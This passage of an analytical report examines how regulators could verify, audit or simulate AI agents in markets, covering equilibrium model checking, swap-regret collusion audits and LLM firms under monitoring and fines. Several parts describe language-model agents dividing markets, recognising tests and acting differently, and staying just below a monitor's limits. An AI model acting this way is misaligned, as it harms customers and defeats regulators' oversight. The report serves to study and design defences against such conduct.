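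A rule-maker may care less about what A could force than about what would happen if every firm pursued its own interests. Rational verification means computing whether a property holds in some or all of a model's Nash equilibria. To do this, the analyst has to add a goal for each player to the model.

Suppose A wants two-thirds of the market and B wants to prevent this. Without the contract, A doesn't get two-thirds in any equilibrium, because if it did, B could do better by always investing. A gets two-thirds in every equilibrium when the contract is in place.

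The answer can change if B has a different goal. Suppose there is no contract and B's owner cares only about never spending money on investment. In one equilibrium, B never invests and A takes two-thirds unopposed. In another, A never invests, because B threatens to respond by investing for ever. Carrying out this threat would defeat B's goal, but the strategies still form a Nash equilibrium because B never has to act on the threat. A stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, rules out such empty threats. An analyst who relied on the second Nash equilibrium would wrongly conclude that B might be safe.

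A claim about all equilibria can also be true simply because there are none. *Natural Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2019) gives an example in which an established company and a newcomer each choose one of two designs for a product. The established company wants the products to look different, and the newcomer wants them to look alike. Unless the companies can randomise, one of them always has a reason to switch, so there is no equilibrium. "The established company wins in every equilibrium" is then trivially true, and so is the same statement about the newcomer.

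An analyst should therefore first check that an equilibrium exists. If none exists, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) proposes testing the property against responses that are as rational as possible.

### How large a model can the tools handle?

Gutierrez and colleagues built EVE, a program for rational verification, and compared it with two others, PRALINE and MCMAS. One test used a network of computers that hold copies of the same data and regularly exchange updates. The programs had to check that in every equilibrium at least one computer keeps returning to serve customers. The table gives the running times in seconds on a desktop PC, with a limit of two hours.

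| Players | States | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.08 | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.26 | 27.85 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.41 | 548.82 | 3,272.57 |
| 5 | 32 | 25.77 | Over 7,200 | Over 7,200 |
| 6 | 64 | 336.42 | Over 7,200 | Over 7,200 |
| 7 | 128 | Over 7,200 | Over 7,200 | Over 7,200 |

EVE did better with a voting protocol, finishing a similar check for eight players in about 12 minutes. These systems are still tiny compared with a market of five firms, each with 15 possible prices and 100 possible levels of cash, which has more than seven quadrillion states. The increase in computer speed since 2020 would not make up the difference.

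The choice of program can also change the answer. In another test, EVE found an equilibrium in a game where the other two reported none. EVE let players react to one another's actions, while the others let them react only to the resulting states. In a market, a firm limited in this way would see that its own sales had fallen but not that a rival had cut its price.

The slow running times come partly from the difficulty of the problem itself. When players' goals can be any formula in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing sequences of events, the problem is "2EXPTIME-complete", which means that the time needed in the worst case grows roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) showed that simpler goals make the problem considerably easier. If each player wants to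 maximize its long-run average payoff, which is a reasonable description of many firms, the memory needed grows only polynomially. The problem becomes easier still if the property being checked has the form "if these conditions keep recurring, so do those".

Some versions of this question are undecidable, which means that no program can answer every case correctly. This happens when a game has more than two players and they cannot see its whole state. The second condition is common in markets because firms normally hide their costs and plans.

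Brice proved another such result for energy games, in which each player has to keep a balance from falling below zero, as a firm must avoid running out of cash. A program can eventually find an equilibrium that gives each player an outcome within a specified range if one exists, but it may search forever if none does. A regulator therefore cannot count on a program to prove that no equilibrium leads to dominance, even when that is true, although many individual models may still be easy to settle.

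Brice notes that the question is also undecidable when players may randomize and each maximizes its expected payoff. It becomes decidable if all players are extremely risk-averse or extremely risk-seeking, but few firms have such extreme attitudes to risk.

### Players who cannot follow a complicated plan

Equilibrium analysis predicts contests between unequal players poorly because it assumes that each player has found a best reply to the others. KataGo lost to the ring attack even though it had a sound defence. ATL has the same weakness, because "B has a strategy" is true in it even if the strategy has a million conditions and nobody at B could write it down or follow it.

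Jamroga and colleagues deal with this by limiting the size of strategies. In their logic, NatATL, a strategy is an ordered list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the player follows the first rule that applies. The size of a strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions, ignoring brackets. The formula ⟨⟨B⟩⟩≤k means that B has a strategy of size k or less that works whatever the others do. The opponents' strategies have no size limit, so the logic suits a simple firm that faces a much cleverer one.

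Take the original investment game again, but suppose that an investment counts only if it goes into the kind of lamp that will sell that season. Large lamps sell if interest rates have risen or house building has grown, but not both. Otherwise, small lamps sell. A always invests in the right kind. B can protect its share with these rules:

1. If rates have risen and building has grown, invest in small lamps.
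2. If rates have risen, invest in large lamps.
3. If building has grown, invest in large lamps.
4. Otherwise, invest in small lamps.

The first condition has three symbols ("rates", "and", "building") and the others have one each, counting "otherwise" as a condition that is always true, so the strategy has size 6. With conditions built from "and", "or" and "not", no list of size 5 gives the right answer in all four kinds of season. A firm limited to size 5 will make a mistake in at least one kind, and A reaches two-thirds if that kind comes up twice. However limited B was, it would count as safe in ATL and in an equilibrium analysis in which it wanted to stop A. In NatATL, B's safety depends on whether it can use a strategy of size 6.

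Limiting strategies also makes checking easier. Jamroga and colleagues found that when players have no memory of earlier states, deciding whether a given player wins in some equilibrium takes far less computation than the doubly exponential amount needed in the general case. They also found, in *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* (2019), that hiding part of the game from the players usually makes checking no harder, unlike in the undecidable cases above. Aruta, Malvone and Murano have since built a program for such checks, described in *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024).

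The size of a strategy is only a rough measure of skill, however. Jamroga and colleagues note that their limit applies to a strategy's sophistication, not to how much computing it takes to find. A person could copy the attack on KataGo, for example, but discovering it took a specially trained program. Under this measure, an AI agent whose main advantage was finding short strategies that its rivals had overlooked would look no stronger than those rivals. It is also unclear what size to assign to a language model, which doesn't choose its actions from a short list of rules.

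In their analysis of equilibria, Jamroga and colleagues gave all players the same limit on strategy size. A contest between unequal agents would need a separate limit for each player, which they mentioned but did not work out. In *Reasoning about Human-Friendly Strategies in Repeated Keyword Auctions*, Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2022) developed a form of Strategy Logic in which each strategy can have its own limit.

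They applied it to the auctions in which search engines sell advertising places. Advertisers bid for each click, the highest bidders get the best places, and each winner pays the next bid below their own. The model includes every advertiser's private value for a click, and the bidding strategies are lists of rules that can refer to earlier rounds. This is the closest any of these logics has come to a real market, but the model still covers only an auction's rules, with bids in fixed steps and a finite list of possible values.

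### Attempts with language models

Language models are hard to verify because the same prompt can produce different answers. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), one solution is to verify a probability, such as a 99 percent chance of avoiding bankruptcy, and another is to remove the randomness.

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) took the second approach in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. Their program describes the current state to a language model in words, reads an action from its reply, and adds every state that action could lead to. It repeats this until it finds no new states, then a model checker computes the exact probability of an unsafe outcome. One of their test environments was a toy stock market, where the language model had to buy, sell or hold until its capital reached 50, without losing everything.

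This is a proof about a language model's behaviour, but a narrow one. The agent has no memory, and the researchers fixed the random seeds so that it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A new prompt or a new version of the model would require a new proof. The stock market contains no rival traders, so the result cannot show whether one agent would dominate another.

The nearest result about competition comes from a board game. *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability* (2025) describes a Connect Four program that its developers wrote with a language model. A model checker proved that the program wins from six fixed openings, whatever its opponent does. The full game was too large for the checker, and the program can lose from other positions.

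Work on negotiating agents is at an earlier stage. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no known case of researchers using formal verification to prove that language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. The paper's software checks each message against the protocol during the negotiation. This check is fast enough for live use, but it proves nothing about what the agents could achieve over many rounds.

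Language models may be more useful as assistants to people doing verification. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026), a language model proposes simple strategies and a NatATL model checker tests them. The language model's errors do little harm, because the checker rejects strategies that don't work. But the language model's failure to find a strategy doesn't prove that none exists. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses language models to turn plain-language requirements into formulas. Mistakes in translation are more dangerous, because the checker could then correctly prove a formula that doesn't match the requirement.

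None of these projects has verified a real market, and there appears to be no published proof that an AI agent cannot come to dominate one.

### From the model to the market

Blockchain systems should be among the easiest institutions to verify, because their rules are already computer code. *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (2024) describes a program that proves whether others can harm honest participants and whether anyone can gain by departing from a protocol. The researchers tried it on 15 models, five of them based on real protocols.

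But such programs examine one protocol at a time, as *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (2025) points out, and protocols interact. The attacker who took over Beanstalk won the vote with a loan from outside the protocol. A model of Beanstalk's voting rules alone might have yielded a valid proof that nobody without a fortune could win a two-thirds majority, but the attacker could still have borrowed enough to win the vote and take the money.

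Analysts can guard against some mistakes by making the model deliberately pessimistic, giving the leading firm every move it might have and its rivals only the moves they certainly have. If the leader cannot force its way to dominance in that model, it cannot do so in a real market where it has fewer options and its rivals have more. But a route to dominance in the model may not exist in reality, so analysts have to check whether each step is possible. In the investment game, for example, B might find another supplier or persuade a court to cancel the contract.

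Pessimistic assumptions about known moves do not cover tactics that nobody has imagined. An analyst could represent such tactics with a wildcard move that lets the leader block any single action by a rival. But one blocked action was enough to reverse the result for A and B, so very few competitive markets would pass this test. The method is better suited to institutions whose software rejects every move not on a fixed list, such as a sealed-bid auction or a school admissions system, provided the analyst also models what participants can do outside the institution.

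## What can audits and simulations detect?

A regulator who cannot list every move an AI agent could make can still examine what the agent did. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a way to test pricing software using only one seller's own records. The test measures swap regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned by replacing each price, every time it was charged, with a particular other price.

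### Reading a price history

If both lamp shops charge $10, North earns $200 a day, but it would have earned $300 by charging $9 against South's $10. Its regret is therefore $100 a day. If both charge $9, North earns $150 and would have sold nothing at $10, so it has no regret.

The calculation holds South's prices fixed and leaves out any punishment that a price cut would have provoked. A colluding shop keeps its price high to avoid that punishment, so collusion that depends on threats shows up as regret, even if nobody can find a threat in the software. The test also detects the seller that kept prices high without threats by charging random prices. That seller averaged about 12 cents a day and would have earned 49 cents a day by always charging 49 cents, one cent less than its rival.

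If every seller's swap regret is close to zero, their prices come close to a correlated equilibrium, in which each seller's price is its best reply given what it can infer from that price about the others' prices. For the lamp shops, the only correlated equilibrium is for both to charge $9. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reaches a related result for domination-avoiding algorithms, which, under a condition on the gaps between payoffs, include every algorithm that guarantees no swap regret.

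Ordinary regret, which compares the seller's earnings with those from the best single price, would miss some collusion. In an example from the 2024 paper, customers value each of two products at a random amount between $0 and $1. One seller, whose product costs it 10 cents, can recognise customers who value both products at 50 cents or less. It charges them 30 cents and everyone else 66 cents, the same as its rival, although competitive prices would be about 50 and 55 cents. It earns about 17.8 cents per visitor, slightly more than it would have earned with any single price. But it would have earned about 19.1 cents if it had charged 60 cents whenever it charged 66.

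### Sales that never happened

North's records show how many lamps it sold each day at $10, but not how many it would have sold at $9. The auditor can estimate this if North sometimes varies its price at random. Suppose North charges $9 on a random tenth of days. The auditor counts each sale on those days ten times, counts nothing for the other days, and averages over all days. If North had cut its price only before holidays, the estimate would be too high.

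Good pricing software has to randomise anyway. Hartline's review includes a proof that no deterministic algorithm can keep its regret low in every possible environment.

The original test required the seller to have some chance of charging each possible price in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) dropped that requirement. If the seller never charges a certain price, the auditor assumes it would have sold as much as at the next lower price it does charge. If there is no lower one, the auditor assumes every customer would have bought. A shop that had only ever charged $9 for a lamp would therefore appear to have missed the chance to sell just as many at $10. This gives honest sellers a reason to experiment and puts the burden of proof on them.

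The test needs a lot of data. The table applies the researchers' formula to a seller with ten possible prices. With 95 percent probability, a seller passes if its regret, estimated in this pessimistic way, is below the threshold, and fails if that regret is more than twice the threshold. A seller between those two levels could pass or fail.

| How often the seller charges its least-used price | Threshold, as a share of the top price | Pricing rounds that are enough |
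|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 20 million |
| 10% | 5% | 80 million |
| 1% | 5% | 6.8 billion |

Completing 80 million rounds would take about 9,000 years for a shop that repriced every hour, but 80 days for a website that drew a new price for each of a million daily visitors. The formula gives a number of rounds that is guaranteed to be enough, so fewer may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their method best suits online markets with heavy traffic.

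### Who passes the test?

An auditor who doesn't know what North pays for its lamps has to consider a range of costs and use whichever gives the lowest regret. Suppose $8 is a plausible cost per lamp. At that cost, North would earn $100 a day whether it sold to half the customers at $10 or to all of them at $9. The auditor would therefore calculate zero regret, even though North's real cost is $6 and it is overcharging.

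The 2025 paper describes a simulation in which this happened without any deceit. Two sellers, whose goods cost them 10 and 20 cents, used Q-learning. They usually settled on prices of 60 and 65 cents, above the equilibrium prices of 50 and 55. The first seller's estimated regret was 1.2 cents at its true cost but only 0.3 cents at an assumed cost of 30 cents. It would have passed an audit with a threshold of 0.6 cents. The paper proposes investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry, which requires more than a price history.

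The test also misses high prices that result from fast repricing. In the example based on Brown and MacKay's work, the fast seller made its most profitable reply, so it has no regret. The slow seller, which gained less from the high prices, has a tiny regret of 14 cents, the extra profit it could have earned by charging $4.02 instead of $4.29 against the same rival price.

A firm that becomes dominant by competing honestly passes too, because Hartline and colleagues designed the test so that optimising never counts as collusion. If South's lamps cost $9.50 and North takes every customer at $9, North has no regret. A monopolist that charges the monopoly price has none either. To detect dominance, an auditor would also have to track market shares and see whether the leader keeps its customers when its price goes up. The random price changes in the records would help, but they show only how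 customers respond in the short run.

Some innocent sellers would fail the audit. Regret counts only profit from the same round, so a new shop that sold below any plausible cost for a month to attract customers would look as bad as a dominant firm that did so to ruin a rival. Software that optimises badly would also fail. The researchers don't regard this as a serious problem, because a firm that wants profits has little reason to use such software.

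An alternative to auditing is to forbid pricing programs to exchange information, even indirectly through their prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that a blanket ban would also prevent competitive learning. Their proof builds on a simple case, in which a learner chooses among three actions for 1,000 rounds:

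| | Each of rounds 1–500 | Each of rounds 501–1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | +0.5 | −1 | −250 |
| Action 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No single action earns more than zero, but a learner with no swap regret must earn about 250 or more, because it has to abandon Action 1 soon enough after conditions change. It gains by using information it picks up along the way. When the changing conditions are a rival's behaviour, that information comes from the rival without any agreement. The theorem concerns specially constructed games, so it doesn't show how often this matters in real markets. The researchers would prefer statistical tests, legal protection for programs that pass them, and closer scrutiny of companies that supply several competitors.

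### Solving a simulated game

An audit works only after an agent has been selling for some time, so getting an earlier warning requires running the agents in a simulation. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* raises doubts about testing pricing software this way, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the real inputs may be quite different from the ones tested.

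Empirical game-theoretic analysis makes simulations more systematic. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) describes more than twenty years of its use on auctions, markets, recreational games and computer security. It suits situations that a program can simulate but that are too complicated to write as equations. *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013) sets out the usual steps. The analyst starts with a few promising strategies, simulates combinations of them many times, and puts the average payoffs in a table. The analyst then solves the table for an equilibrium, uses the result to think of further strategies, adds them and repeats the process.

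*Position: Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) gives a small example. Two owners, here called Rosa and Tom, each choose an AI agent to bargain over a contract. Both can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and Tom can add a tool that looks up market prices. Each cell gives Rosa's payoff, then Tom's. The payoffs come from a formula, but an analyst would read a table of simulated averages the same way.

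| | Rosa: expensive | Rosa: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Tom: expensive | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Tom: cheap | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Tom: expensive, with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Tom: cheap, with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Without the tool, the only equilibrium is for both to choose the cheap model, which gives Rosa 4.62 and Tom 3.85. Once the tool is available, Tom adds it and they get 3.90 each, a gain of only 0.05 for Tom and a loss of 0.72 for Rosa. An analyst who had not thought of the tool would have predicted the wrong division of the gains.

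A table of results between KataGo and ordinary Go programs would have shown KataGo winning almost every game, until somebody added the ring attack, which beat it. Audits and simulations could miss a weakness in the same way when the stakes are much larger.

Simulated averages are also noisy. Suppose payoffs in a single run have a standard deviation of 1, and the true difference between Tom's two cheap options is 0.05. With 20 runs per combination, the estimates would rank the two options in the wrong order about 44 percent of the time. It would take about 3,200 runs of each to make the true difference twice as large as its standard error. Several of the language model experiments described above had 3 to 21 runs per condition, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a small advantage that could build up over thousands of deals.

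### From the simulation to the market

A simulation tests a model together with its prompt. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 set much higher prices under one set of instructions than under another, although neither mentioned collusion. Since owners choose the prompts, an analyst could treat each prompt as a separate strategy in the table. The prediction would then depend on which prompts owners have a reason to use, rather than on the one the experimenter wrote.

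An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmarks showing that language models can do this. A simulated shop with a few oddly named suppliers may be easy to recognise as a test, and it is hard to guess whether the results would then understate or overstate how aggressive or dishonest an agent would be in a real business. The agent might behave well in the simulation but be more aggressive with real customers, or it might think the shop is only a game and lie more freely than it would in a real business.

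Even an agent that behaves the same way in both settings can get different results, because other people respond to it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call this the "train-test-deploy gap". Suppose North's agent learns from old records that South runs out of lamps every Sunday, and so raises its Sunday price. A test on those records would show a profit, but South may order more lamps once it notices. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the more aggressively an agent exploits a pattern, the faster people, institutions and algorithms change their behaviour and remove the pattern.

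Their argument explains why a good test result may not last, but it is too strong if they mean that rivals' responses always erode an advantage. For years, high-speed trading firms responded to one another by buying faster equipment, yet the profit per opportunity hardly changed. Responses can also help the leader, as when a slow seller raises its price because it expects a fast rival to follow.

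Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing agents against opponents that adapt. Repeatedly adding strategies to a payoff table partly does this. It is harder to include a legislature or a group of angry customers, whose responses may take years and change the rules of the game.

### Adding a referee

Many simulations, including the vending-machine games, leave out enforcement. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the paper by Pierucci and colleagues, measured the effect of enforcement. In each run, two firms controlled by language models repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce. Such firms can collude by dividing the market so that each dominates one good.

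The researchers ran each of three conditions 90 times. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts contained a written ban. In the third, monitoring software checked the market data for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. The firms saw a notice about their status every round.

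| | No rules | Written ban only | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe market division | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe division | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban reduced severe cases from 45 runs to 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more under the ban than they did without rules. Monitoring with penalties reduced severe cases to five and lowered average market division in all six pairings of models. A forecast based on the games without monitoring would therefore have greatly overestimated market division in a monitored market.

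If collusion brings a firm an extra $1,000 and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty has to be at least $4,000 to deter it. Such a penalty deters an agent that cares only about profit, as long as the agent cannot avoid detection.

The experiment probably overstates how well this would work elsewhere. The monitor looked for concentration and specialisation, and the researchers used closely related measures to judge whether collusion had fallen. An agent could learn to stay just below the limits while still keeping prices high, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. The fall in profit also includes the fines, so it doesn't measure what customers saved.

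The monitor also has the opposite weakness to a regret audit, because it might penalise a firm that had won its customers by offering a better price, which competition law allows. Firms could get relief from penalties only while the sum of their squared market shares was at most 0.65 (6,500 on the percentage scale used above). With two firms, the leader could therefore have no more than about 77 percent of sales.

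Madmon and Tennenholtz would intervene earlier, when owners choose their agents. They propose mediators, such as platforms or regulators, to limit the available agents, change the payoffs or coordinate the owners' choices. In the bargaining example, banning the price tool would raise the total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47. But Tom would lose 0.05, which would give him a small reason to oppose the ban.

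A promise of payment can change people's choices without the payment ever being made. Suppose Rosa and Tom must choose whether their agents negotiate in ordinary language or a structured format. Rosa gets 5 and Tom 3 if both choose ordinary language, Rosa gets 3 and Tom 5 if both choose the structured format, and each loses 2 if their choices differ. A mediator promises Rosa an extra 6 if she chooses ordinary language and Tom doesn't. Ordinary language is now better for her whatever Tom does, so Tom chooses it too and the mediator owes nothing.

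But the mediator has also decided that Rosa gets 5 and Tom gets 3. It could have made the same promise to Tom and reversed the result, or tossed a coin to decide which format to recommend, giving each 4 on average. A marketplace that ran the mediator and also sold goods could choose whichever version favored its own agent. Auditors of such a market need the mediator's records as well as the sellers'.

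### Measuring surprise

None of these methods shows whether an outcome was unanticipated. That requires forecasts, recorded before the agents compete, that give probabilities for the possible winners and for a list of possible winning tactics. The list must be fixed in advance because its level of detail affects how surprising a win looks. Hardly any win will look surprising if one category is "lower costs", but nearly every win will if the categories specify exact prices. The list also needs an entry for "something else". If forecasters give that entry a 5 percent chance in each of 40 separate contests, they should expect about two such wins. If their forecasts were accurate, 12 or more would occur by chance less than once in a million sets of 40 contests.

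People who have not seen the forecasts should then read the agents' logs and classify each win. They should record separately whether the winner broke a rule, because otherwise an unexpected fraud would count as evidence of lawful ingenuity. The forecasts should stay secret until the contest ends, because an agent that found them could choose a tactic that nobody had listed.

The Traveller tournament came close to this design by accident, because the game's designers had predicted the best fleet before Eurisko won with a very different one. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues moved toward this design more deliberately by fixing their penalties and detection rules before collecting the final runs. That guards against adjusting the rules to fit the results, but it doesn't measure whether the agents' tactics surprised anyone.

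Forecasters should also predict contests between human teams under the same rules. If "something else" wins just as often in those contests, the game is hard to predict no matter who plays it, and the surprises are not evidence that AI agents are unusually inventive.
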